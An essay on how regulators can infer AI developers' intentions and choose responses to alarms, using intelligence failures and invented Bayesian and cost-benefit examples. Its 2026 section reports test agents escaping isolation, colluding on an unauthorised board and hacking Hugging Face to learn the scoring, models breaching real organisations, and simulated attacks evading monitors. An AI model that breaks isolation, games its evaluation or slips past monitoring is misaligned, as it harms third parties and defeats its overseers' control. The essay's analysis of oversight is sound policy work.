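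Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained why capability is a poor guide to intentions. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe, so two states that want only security can end up arming against each other. The danger is greatest when observers can't tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Frontier AI is often just as hard to classify. A model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or exploit them, and a foreign government that sees only the model's test score can't tell which the owner intends.

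People who prefer to judge by capability argue that intentions are hidden and can change overnight, whereas an army takes years to build. A company can get a new chief executive, or a government can take control of it, while its data centres stay where they are, which is a good reason not to rely on a developer's present goodwill. But this difference in speed is smaller for AI. If capability doubles every four months, an estimate from last winter may be as out of date as an old estimate of intent.

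More information may not settle the matter either. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that reorganising intelligence agencies cannot prevent major failures, because evidence is ambiguous and leaders' psychology does more damage than analysts missing relevant facts. Yarhi-Milo later studied how people judge their adversaries. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, covering British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan administrations.

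Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge an adversary's intentions. They might look at its military capabilities, at actions that require sacrifice, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, or at whatever holds their attention. The records fitted the last explanation best. Leaders give great weight to vivid information, such as their impressions of the people they meet, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the military equipment they are organised to count. Leaders who already distrust an adversary may dismiss even a concession that requires sacrifice as a trick. A minister who has had dinner with a company's founder may therefore disagree about the company's intentions with an agency that tracks its chips, and neither may be looking at the best evidence. Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right.

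### What secrecy and cooperation are worth as evidence

An action is good evidence of intent only if developers with different intentions would act differently. Yarhi-Milo describes the usual theory, in which an action that requires no sacrifice is uninformative because a hostile state could take it as easily as a friendly one. An informative action uses up resources that the state can't recover, or restricts what it can do later. By this standard, a company's statement that it cares about safety is weak evidence. Letting an inspector examine unreleased models is stronger evidence, because a company with a forbidden project risks exposure, while an innocent one loses mostly time.

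An invented example using the odds form of Bayes' rule shows the difference. A regulator thinks 10% of developers like the one it is investigating have a hostile purpose and the rest are merely commercial. Among these developers, 90% of the hostile ones and 60% of the commercial ones conceal their most capable model. The regulator then offers a confidential inspection by a neutral body, which 80% of hostile developers and 10% of commercial ones would refuse.

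| Out of 1,000 developers | Hostile | Merely commercial | Share that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Conceal their best model | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Conceal it and refuse inspection | 72 | 54 | 57% |
| Conceal it but accept inspection | 18 | 486 | 4% |

Concealment has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it raises the probability of a hostile purpose from 10% to about 14%. If the developer then refuses the inspection, which has a ratio of 8, the probability rises to about 57%. Accepting the inspection would instead lower it to about 4%.

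The 57% figure is based on the assumption that commercial developers that conceal their models are no more likely to refuse than those that don't. That is doubtful, since a company that dislikes publicity probably dislikes inspectors too. In the extreme case, every commercial refusal would come from a company that also conceals. With a 10% refusal rate among all 900 commercial developers, 90 of the 540 that conceal would refuse. The regulator would then face 72 hostile developers and 90 commercial ones, so the probability that any one of them is hostile would be 44%. That is lower than 57%, but a refusal would still be strong evidence of hostility.

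A badly designed inspection would make a developer's answer even less informative. If companies feared that inspectors would leak their methods to competitors, 40% of the commercial developers with a concealed model, or 216 companies, might refuse. The probability that a developer that refused was hostile would then fall to 25%. If the inspectors could visit only rooms that the developer chose, hostile developers would have less to fear, and perhaps only 40% of them would refuse. With the other figures unchanged, a refusal would then raise the probability to 40%, and an acceptance would only return it to 10%, its level before the concealment was taken into account. So a regulator that wants to learn something from the answer has to design an inspection that innocent companies can safely accept but that would expose guilty ones.

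### Iraq before 2003

The example leaves out a developer that has no forbidden project but has something else to hide. Saddam Hussein's Iraq was in roughly that position before the 2003 American invasion.

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and was again producing chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 tonnes of them. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991, no stocks of biological agents and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons. In *Case Study: Iraq* (2005), the presidential commission that examined the failure did not blame the analysts for suspecting Iraq. Saddam had used chemical weapons, deceived inspectors and failed to account for stocks he had declared. American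 agencies had also badly underestimated his nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and didn't want to be fooled again.

The commission complained that analysts came to presume this reasonable hypothesis was true and began to require proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. They judged that a shipment of high-strength aluminium tubes was meant for enriching uranium, although the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a "cover story". Nearly all the information about the mobile plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

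The commission describes a theory that almost nothing could disprove. Bayes' rule does not allow this, because if concealment makes a hostile purpose more likely, openness must make it less likely. In the example above, concealment raised the probability from 10% to 14%, while openness would lower it to 2.7%. An analyst who becomes more suspicious in either case is no longer using the evidence. One precaution is to write down, before the inspectors go in, which findings would reduce the suspicion and by how much.

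Iraq's conduct made the error easier. The CIA review *Misreading Intentions* (January 2006) reports that Iraq's leaders secretly destroyed much of what they had not declared, along with the evidence of it, when the first inspections proved more intrusive than they had expected. The National Security Archive (2012), a research group, later obtained the review. In passages that Time quoted, the CIA says that Iraq's later moves towards openness were clumsy but genuine, and that they "seemed to confirm" that it could hide forbidden programmes. Iraq's earlier pattern of "cheat and retreat" made its new claims hard to believe.

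In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that, in an intercepted conversation, an Iraqi commander had ordered another to remove references to "nerve agents". Powell presented this as obstruction, but an order to clean up for inspectors would have sounded the same. A later Pentagon study judged his reading mistaken and connected such orders with the removal of traces of old weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*.

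In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains why Iraq struggled to prove its innocence. Both further admissions and continued denial made other countries unlikely to lift their sanctions. The leadership also had trouble controlling its subordinates. Even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, officials acted as if they had something to hide, according to a summary of a seminar Braut-Hegghammer gave at the Belfer Center. Similarly, an AI company's chief executive might promise inspectors full cooperation while a middle manager deletes records of an old security failure because she fears losing her job.

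Refusing inspection is weaker evidence of a hostile purpose if some commercial developers refuse in order to hide an old breach. Suppose that 100 of the 540 commercial developers with a concealed model have such a breach and refuse as often as hostile developers do, while the other 440 still refuse 10% of the time. Then 80 refusals would come from developers hiding an old breach, 72 from hostile developers and 44 from developers with ordinary commercial secrets. The probability that a refusal came from a hostile developer would be 37% rather than 57%, and an old breach would be the most likely explanation. An amnesty for past breaches that developers report by a certain date might remove many of these cases, which would make later refusals stronger evidence of a hostile purpose.

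Better reasoning would not necessarily have produced the right answer in 2002. According to *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's book on intelligence failures, Jervis judges that the agencies' reading of Saddam's motives was far more plausible than the alternatives. On this view, the agencies' serious failure was presenting that reading with such certainty. The commission thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth, but it also faulted them for not telling policymakers how thin the evidence was.

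### The Yom Kippur War

Israel made the opposite error in 1973. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon on 6 October. Israeli military intelligence had concluded only at about 4.30 that morning that war was coming, and it expected the attack at six in the evening.

*Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) starts from the fact that Israel had ample and accurate reports of enemy movements but misjudged what the enemy meant to do. The state inquiry, the Agranat Commission, explained why in a partial report, published in English as *Israel: What Went Wrong on October 6?* (1974). Military intelligence held firmly to a theory called "the conception": Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and Syria would attack only together with Egypt.

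In 1973, forces of unprecedented size stood along Israel's fronts with Egypt and Syria. Israeli military intelligence thought Egypt would not go to war without aircraft it did not yet have, so it decided that the Syrians were there for defence and the Egyptians for an exercise. At a meeting with the prime minister on 3 October, nobody disagreed when an intelligence officer said that a joint war did not seem likely, because Egypt and Syria had not changed their view of the balance of forces.

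The theory was roughly right about Egypt's capability but wrong about its aims. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), Israeli analysts assumed that victory for the Arab states meant retaking by force the land they had lost in 1967. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, instead wanted a war that would bring in the superpowers and force negotiations, so his army needed to hold some territory for only a few days. American analysts made a similar mistake. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* says that they expected Arab military weakness to prevent an attack, and did not explore whether leaders might fight for political ends at the risk of losing. Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* says that some had recognised that Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose, but judged in the end that he would not.

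In 1973 Israeli analysts inferred a lack of intent from a lack of capability, and in 2002 analysts inferred a capability largely from what they believed about intent. Someone watching AI companies could repeat the Israeli mistake by assuming that a developer too far behind its rivals to win the race won't try anything dangerous. But a company about to run out of money may have more reason to gamble than the leader does, and a state project may need only a brief advantage to extract a concession, and may not care that it would lose a longer contest.

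Brookings recommends that analysts keep a second, fully worked-out theory in reserve and collect evidence for it too, because an agency that looks only for signs supporting its main theory will find little else. This is sound advice for a regulator, though following it takes staff and money. Oren (2022), in *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, points out that historians and officials still dispute whether the intelligence service or the politicians deserve more of the blame for 1973. The Agranat Commission also thought that, even without knowing Sadat's intentions, the chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up of reserves at the start of the week before the war, based on the data he already had.

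### The incidents of 2026

Outsiders had several chances to judge AI companies' intentions in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

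METR's finding concerns the agents' aims, not OpenAI's state of mind. The evidence about OpenAI's state of mind fits some of the four categories much better than others.

It is very unlikely that OpenAI attacked Hugging Face on purpose. A company that wanted to do so would be unlikely to use hundreds of agents that left written records, and it is hard to see what OpenAI stood to gain. OpenAI also published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research investigate, cooperation that a guilty developer would avoid.

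OpenAI also looks unlikely to have known about the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. This suggests that nobody who could have stopped the agents was following what they did. But the dates come from OpenAI. Internal alerts and messages from those days would be better evidence, because they would show whether anyone had noticed earlier and kept quiet.

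Negligence or recklessness is harder to dismiss, and one of OpenAI's own claims supports the critics. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). The system uses an AI monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning. If it works as described, the warning signs were present and a machine could have found them. Critics can fairly ask why a company testing hundreds of agents skilled at hacking did not already have such a monitor running. In OpenAI's defence, detecting a past attack is easier than detecting a new one, because engineers who design a monitor after an incident know what to look for.

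Whether the company was reckless or merely negligent depends on what its staff had been told about the agents' isolation before the test began. The public record described here does not show what they had been told. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, and investigators with the power to demand documents could find out.

Anthropic disclosed similar failures on 30 July. Three of its models, one of them for internal use only, had broken into three real organisations during tests that went back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic said the tests were misconfigured. If so, the company did not intend the models to reach real targets, and the charge would be negligence at most. A harsher reading is that a developer should confirm that the targets are fake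 before letting a model practise attacks, and that a mistake affecting three organisations suggests a poor procedure rather than a single lapse.

The delay before disclosure could also count for or against the company. It may have learned of the breaches late, spent weeks checking them, or known early and waited. These possibilities imply different states of mind, and the length of the delay alone cannot distinguish them. A regulator would need to know when a manager first learned of each breach and when the company told the victims. A rule requiring companies to notify victims within, say, 72 hours of discovery would make the date of notification much easier to interpret.

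A regulator should judge a company's failure in light of what the company learned from earlier ones. According to Scribner, Anthropic has reported that 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks escaped its monitoring in all ten trials, and that only eight were caught every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has repaired. Publishing results like these is a sign of good faith, because a company that wanted to mislead people would hide them. It also means the company can't later claim it didn't know about the gaps. If an agent did harm through one of them, and the company had kept running it without other protection, the company would have been reckless.

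Developers have an incentive not to test their safeguards, because one that tests them and publishes the results can later face a charge of recklessness, while one that never tests them faces only a charge of negligence. A regulator can correct this by making failure to test a violation in itself and by giving developers a fixed period to repair any weakness they report.

### Whether a red line should ignore intent

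Some people conclude from these difficulties that a red line should ignore intent. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whatever OpenAI intended. If a rule applied only to deliberate crossings, every developer would say it had made a mistake, and the regulator would have to prove otherwise while the model kept running. The errors over Iraq and Egypt also show that experienced analysts with large budgets can misread a government for years, and a line that depends only on conduct would not require anyone to judge intent.

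Under OpenAI's new internal procedure, responders have 30 minutes after the monitor raises an alert to identify it as a false alarm. Otherwise, they must pause the activity. Nobody has to decide what the agent, or the engineer who set it to work, was trying to do.

This argument is convincing about where to put the red line and what to do in the first few hours after an alarm. It is less convincing about what to do after that, because a measure that corrects a careless developer may help a hostile one.

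| State of mind | Likely reaction to a private warning | Response more likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Hides the project or hurries to finish it | Secure the computers and records before the developer learns of the suspicion |
| Knowledge | Plays for time, because carrying on is profitable | A binding order, with penalties larger than the profit |
| Recklessness | Promises more care and takes the next gamble | Outside approval before each risky run |
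| Negligence | Investigates and repairs the fault | A warning, technical help and a deadline |

Treating negligence as a hostile plan also does harm. If a regulator raids a company that would have responded to a phone call, the company may call in its lawyers and tell its staff to write nothing down. The regulator then loses the cooperation it needed to find the fault, and other companies learn not to report their own faults.

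The two positions are compatible if the red line is defined only by conduct and the regulator considers intent when it chooses a response. The regulator can start with a step that works against any developer. For example, it could have the cloud provider preserve a copy of the computing logs before anyone speaks to the company, then ask for an inspection within 48 hours. This places little burden on a careless developer and makes it harder for a hostile one to destroy evidence. The logs and the developer's answer then give the regulator better evidence of intent than it had when the tripwire was triggered. A foreign government can also request an inspection, but it usually cannot order a cloud provider to keep the logs, so its request also gives a hostile project time to hide.

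## Weighing false alarms against missed warnings

After the monitor's flag in the earlier example, the regulator put the probability of a crossing at 27%. That is ample reason to send inspectors and a terrible reason to destroy a data centre. The right response depends on the probability, but also on what the response would cost if the developer turned out to be innocent and what it would achieve if the developer were guilty. ("Guilty" here means only that the developer has crossed the line, whatever it intended.)

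### The decision threshold

Let F be the cost of using a response against an innocent developer, and B its net benefit against a guilty one, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability of a crossing, then

expected value = p × B − (1 − p) × F

The response is better than doing nothing when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × F. Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + B) > F, so

decision threshold = F / (F + B)

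The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to B. If a response would harm an innocent developer as much as it would help against a guilty one, the threshold is 50%.

The table applies the formula to three responses, with invented values for F and B. A unit could be any fixed amount of harm, such as $10 million. The two probabilities are the regulator's estimates after the flag and after the chip purchase.

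| Response | F | B | Threshold | Expected value at 27% | Expected value at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 | 50 | 2% | 12.7 | 35.7 |
| 90-day halt | 20 | 80 | 20% | 6.9 | 52.0 |
| Destruction of the equipment | 400 | 100 | 80% | −265.7 | −40.0 |

When p is 27%, the halt has passed its threshold, but the inspection is worth almost twice as much. Passing the threshold means only that a response is better than doing nothing, so a regulator that doesn't also compare the responses with one another will tend to overreact. The inspection is worth 51p − 1 and the halt 100p − 20, so the halt is better only when p is above 19/49, or about 39%. Destruction is better than doing nothing above 80%, but better than the halt only above 95%.

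These figures also show when a disagreement about base rates would change the decision. After the flag, someone who started at 0.5% or 2% would choose an inspection, while someone who started at 7.5% would already want a halt. After both signs, someone who started at 0.1% would still choose an inspection, and someone who started at 0.5% would be almost exactly undecided between an inspection and a halt, but none of the four would destroy anything.

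Intent changes the values of B. Suppose the company is merely careless and would fix the fault as soon as inspectors pointed it out, so an inspection prevents 78 units of harm instead of 50. Halting is then the better choice only above 90%, so at 72% the regulator should still send inspectors.

Under the formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh harm to an innocent developer. Many people reject that reasoning for the more violent responses, however large the benefit.

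### How sensitive to make the tripwire

If the regulator's monitor gives each set of computing logs a suspicion score, somebody has to choose the score at which it raises a flag. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1940s and 1950s, describes this choice. The scores of innocent and guilty developers overlap, so a lower cutoff catches more red-line crossings but also raises more false alarms. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) describes the same trade-off in national security, where a policy meant to avoid missing a surprise attack makes a needless war more likely.

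The next table uses the earlier 10,000 cases, of which 200 are crossings. The middle cutoff comes from the earlier example, and all three cutoffs are invented. The last two columns give the total gain if every flag automatically leads to an inspection or a halt, respectively.

| Cutoff | Crossings caught | Crossings missed | Innocent cases flagged | Gain if each flag brings an inspection | Gain if each flag brings a halt |
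|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 | 60 | 98 | 6,902 | 9,240 |
| Middle | 180 | 20 | 490 | 8,510 | 4,600 |
| Low | 196 | 4 | 1,960 | 7,840 | −23,520 |

The middle cutoff is best for inspections, but the high one is best for halts, even though it misses 60 crossings, because a mistaken halt is 20 times as bad as a mistaken inspection. The best cutoff therefore depends on the response it triggers, which is another argument for having two tripwires, with a sensitive one to bring inspectors and a less sensitive one to stop work.

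A regulator can also calculate how strong the evidence must be before a given response is worthwhile:

required likelihood ratio = (F / B) × odds against a crossing before the evidence

With a 2% base rate, the odds against a crossing are 49 to 1. A halt then needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 12.25, and the flag alone has a ratio of 18. Destruction needs a ratio above 196, but the flag and the chip purchase together reach only 126. An inspection needs a ratio above 0.98. Since this is slightly below 1, the regulator would gain slightly by inspecting every developer without any evidence, which is a modest case for routine inspections. It would lose by inspecting developers that the monitor had already cleared, because their probability of a crossing is only about 0.2%.

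Moving the cutoff only exchanges one kind of error for the other. A better monitor would avoid that trade-off. If it caught 180 crossings and flagged only 98 innocent cases, the gain from automatic halts would rise to 12,440.

### What each error really costs

In practice, F and B are hard to estimate, and officials can easily leave out large parts of both.

A false alarm means losing whatever the halted work would have produced. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the dangers that regulation creates or increases "substitute risks", according to the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's 2008 review of Sunstein's book *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books. While regulators test a new drug, for example, people go on dying of the disease it would have treated. A halted AI model might have been helping to find such drugs, or to find flaws in hospital software. A halt could also let a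 less careful competitor take the lead.

One AI researcher told Field and colleagues that setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development, but setting them too late would make them useless when people needed them. Another expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight, because AI might reach one without much happening.

False alarms also make people less willing to act on later alarms. Suppose that officials can expect three genuine alarms over the next ten years, that a halt would be worth 80 units each time, and that a mistaken halt now would lead them to ignore 10% of these alarms. The loss is 0.1 × 3 × 80, or 24 units, which raises F for the halt from 20 to 44 and its threshold from 20% to 35%. The halt would then be worse than doing nothing at 27%, but still the best choice at 72%. The effect might be smaller than this. A false alarm might even make people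 more willing to act on later ones if it shows that the procedure works and that work can resume quickly.

A missed warning allows harm that a response would have prevented, and some of that harm may be permanent. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that once a developer has openly released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them. The same is true of stolen weights. Other developers may also learn from a missed warning that the regulator does not enforce its red lines.

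A missed warning can also lead to overreaction. According to City Journal's *Worst-Case Scenarios*, another review of Sunstein's book, he thinks the American public would have rejected a law like the Patriot Act before the attacks of 11 September 2001, although the threat already existed. The act passed easily afterwards. Someone who wants light regulation of AI therefore also has reason to worry about missed warnings, because the laws that follow a disaster may be much harsher than the halt that would have prevented it.

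Officials do not feel all these costs equally. A company that has lost 90 days of work will complain loudly, whereas nobody can point to the accident that a halt prevented. After a disaster the incentives reverse, and officials may prefer ten false alarms to a single miss. Writing down F and B before an alarm makes them harder to change in response to these pressures, though it doesn't make them accurate.

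Whether an action can be undone is especially important. A regulator can lift a halt the next day and compensate the company, but it can't restore a destroyed data centre or bring back the workers killed there.

### When more evidence is worth waiting for

At 27%, the regulator might prefer to look for the chip purchase before acting. It would expect to find a purchase in 175 of the 670 cases that the monitor flags.

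| Result of the search | Cases | Probability of a crossing | Best response | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained purchase | 175 | 72% | Halt | 52.0 |
| No unexplained purchase | 495 | 11% | Inspection | 4.6 |

Searching first is worth an average of 16.95 units over all 670 cases, and inspecting at once is worth 12.70. The search therefore adds about 4.25 units, and the regulator should wait only if the delay does less harm than that on average. If delay does harm only when the developer is guilty, which is 27% of the time, waiting is a mistake only if that harm exceeds about 16 units.

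All of the 4.25 comes from the 175 cases in which the search changes the decision, because the regulator then orders a halt worth 52.0 instead of an inspection worth 35.7. In the other 495, the regulator would have sent inspectors anyway, so the search adds no value. For the same reason, evidence isn't worth waiting for if it can't change the decision. If evidence of the purchase came from the same faulty logs as the flag, for example, it would raise the probability only to 33%, which is still in the range where an inspection is best.

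If the regulator has ruled out destruction, even a perfect test of whether the developer had crossed the line would be worth only 8.8 units at this point, and weaker evidence would be worth no more. A regulator that delays for months in search of certainty can easily lose more than 8.8 units.

The calculation treats inspecting and waiting as alternatives, which is often wrong. If the regulator can inspect now and still order a halt later just as effectively, it has no reason to wait, and the inspection may produce better evidence than the customs records would. Waiting makes sense mainly when an early inspection would warn a hostile developer, or when the only available response is drastic.

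### The nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Officers watching for nuclear attack during the Cold War had only minutes to decide whether to act on a warning. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack, as did screens at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command. Fighter aircraft took off. Officers then checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning system. The same computer fed all the screens, so together they provided no more evidence of an attack than one screen would have.

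On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he didn't trust the new system. Ground radar detected no missiles. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

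A calculation with invented numbers shows why Petrov's reasoning was sound. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the system would report 99% of attacks but also raised a false alarm one night in 1,000. The report has a likelihood ratio of 990, but it raises the probability of an attack only to about 1%. Now suppose only 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, compared with half of all false alarms. The small number of missiles then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02, which lowers the probability to about 1 in 5,000. The lack of radar confirmation would reduce it further.

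In both cases people checked the alarm against a different kind of evidence before doing anything irreversible. They could take the time to check because each side had missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike, so it could still respond after a short delay. A regulator dealing with a suspicious training run usually has days or weeks, so it should find this kind of check easier.

The two cases are a weaker guide to how often to ignore an alarm. People remember them because the alarms were false, so a reader who knows only these stories could conclude that doing nothing is always the brave choice. The Israeli officers who explained away the Egyptian build-up in 1973 also dismissed a warning, and Egypt attacked. F was also unusually large for the nuclear officers, since a mistaken launch could have killed millions of people. A mistaken 90-day halt would do far less harm, so a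 probability that was far too low for the officers to launch on may be high enough for a regulator to order a halt.

### Acting on a one percent chance

Under one well-known rule, Petrov would have had to treat the attack as certain when his probability was 1%. In November 2001, American intelligence officers told Vice-President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met a Pakistani nuclear scientist. Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our ...". Waldron quotes this in the London Review of Books from a book by the journalist Ron Suskind.

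The rule has a serious argument behind it, which follows from the threshold formula alone. Suppose a 90-day halt would still cause a loss of 20 units if the developer were innocent, but a crossing would lead to a catastrophe and a halt would save 10,000 units. The threshold is then 20/10,020, or about 0.2%. If the possible loss is large enough, a regulator should act on a probability that would normally seem negligible, as people do when they insure their houses against fire. Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* calls the idea a plea for "regulatory insurance", and accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster makes sense.

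The precautionary principle in environmental law is a milder version. The Rio Declaration of 1992, as Stern and Wiener quote it, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone proposing a risky activity to prove that it is safe. Stern and Wiener argue that the US government adopted this stronger approach to terrorism in 2002 and required Iraq to prove that it had no forbidden weapons. They also say that the American right tends to favour precaution in security and oppose it in environmental policy, while the left does the reverse.

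Shifting the burden of proof to the developer lowers the threshold for acting. If a regulator acts unless a developer can show with 99% confidence that it has not crossed the line, the regulator acts whenever the probability of a crossing is above 1%. That may be reasonable for refusing a permit to start a training run. It seems harder to justify for a response as severe as the invasion of Iraq, which could not prove that it had destroyed its weapons.

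#### Invented probabilities

Critics object that nobody knows whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%. In *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data to calibrate such predictions. Jackson and colleagues are much more sympathetic to quantitative methods, but also report that most work on catastrophic AI risk is qualitative and that there are few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios. *The Terrible 'Ifs'* (2008), an article on American defence policy in *Regulation*, finds a similar weakness in cost-benefit analysis generally, because it requires estimates nobody has of a harm's size and likelihood.

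This matters most for small probabilities. In the example with the 0.2% threshold, an expert who estimates 1% expects the halt to gain about 80 units, while one who estimates 0.01% expects it to lose about 19. No test result could show which of them is right. By contrast, for the regulator with the suspicious chip purchase, the halt is best whether they put the probability at 65% or 80%.

The objection also applies to doing nothing. A regulator that declines to act is relying on an estimate that the probability is below 0.2%, and it has no better data for that. The regulator should therefore rely less on the estimate and more on finding responses that would be worthwhile across a wide range of probabilities, which are usually those that impose little burden.

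#### Catastrophic risks on both sides

According to Waldron, Sunstein mainly objects that the one-percent doctrine takes too little account of the harm a response can do. A government that takes responsibility for preventing catastrophes is also responsible for those its own efforts cause. Waldron thinks Iraq shows this clearly, because acting on the chance that Saddam Hussein had forbidden weapons led to tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqi deaths and left the United States unable to use force on the same grounds anywhere else. City Journal gives a similar example from Sunstein, in which a long war against terrorism creates more terrorists.

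Adding such a risk to the formula can greatly weaken the case for acting on small probabilities. Suppose that a crossing has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would do 100,000 units of harm, and that a halt would prevent it. The expected benefit of halting is 1,000 units, and if a mistaken halt does 20 units of harm, the threshold is 2%. Then suppose that the halt has a 0.5% chance of causing an equally bad disaster, perhaps because a reckless competitor takes the lead. The regulator runs that risk whether or not the developer is guilty, so B falls from 1,000 to 500 and F rises from 20 to 520. The threshold becomes 520/1,020, or 51%.

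Defenders of precaution reply that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. The Center for Progressive Reform, an American advocacy group, says in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* that replacing offshore oil drilling with nuclear power involves serious risks either way, but that replacing it with energy conservation does not. This seems right, and the distinction is useful for sorting responses to AI. It is hard to think of a catastrophe that could follow from asking a company for its computing logs, but several could follow from bombing its data centre in another country. The argument from small probabilities therefore supports inspections much better than it supports force.

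#### A rule that would permit almost anything

Under the threshold formula, a regulator can act on a 1% chance of a crossing if the response does little enough harm, but it must still weigh the 99% chance that the developer is innocent, which Cheney's rule leaves out. A regulator that treated the 1% chance as a certainty would destroy the equipment, because destruction has the highest value in the table of responses when a crossing is certain. At the actual 1% chance, destruction has an expected loss of 395 units. If the regulator were watching 40 projects, each with a 2% chance of having crossed the line, it would have to destroy the equipment of all 40, although it should expect fewer than one to have crossed it.

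Some people who oppose torture make an exception for a prisoner who knows where a nuclear bomb is about to explode. Waldron points out that if officials may treat a 1% chance that a prisoner knows this as certain, they may torture almost anybody they suspect. He also describes how American officials came to believe that al-Qaeda was hiding messages inside digital images, and sent soldiers to Grand Central Station several times in 2003. Very little evidence supported the theory, but officials have no reason to check a theory when a rule forbids them from asking how likely it is.

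Almost any large training run might conceivably lead to a catastrophe, so a rule that permits action on a small probability could be used against nearly all of them. A rival government could use the same rule to justify sabotaging careful developers. Anyone who argues for acting on a small probability should therefore have to say what probability would be too small, and what evidence would bring the estimate below that level.

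### The evidence dilemma

AI policy involves the same disagreement. Bengio and colleagues' International AI Safety Report calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report, which more than 100 independent experts helped write, recommends no particular policy, but it describes a middle course that several companies took in 2025. They could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards.

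The dilemma resembles the problem of waiting for the chip purchase, where the regulator knew that a search would produce an answer. Delay is useful only if it brings evidence, and with AI a government may wait a year and learn little, because companies keep the relevant information private and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

Researchers have publicly disagreed about whether governments should wait for strong evidence of a risk before acting on it. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that risks should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt highly committal policies. That year, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied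 in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks and can make it harder to gather the required evidence.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a system can work well for a long time before it fails badly. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, but those nine successes were statistically consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

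They also recall that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation, and point out that five of Bommasani's co-authors had business ties that the essay did not disclose. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. The companies' history is a reason to examine calls for more research closely, and the authors should have disclosed their interests. But neither fact shows that the essay is wrong, and for some policies it is sensible to demand a high standard of evidence, regardless of who asks for it.

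The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it, for instance by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document their risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these produce the missing evidence. A company wrongly caught by a registration threshold only has to do some unnecessary paperwork.

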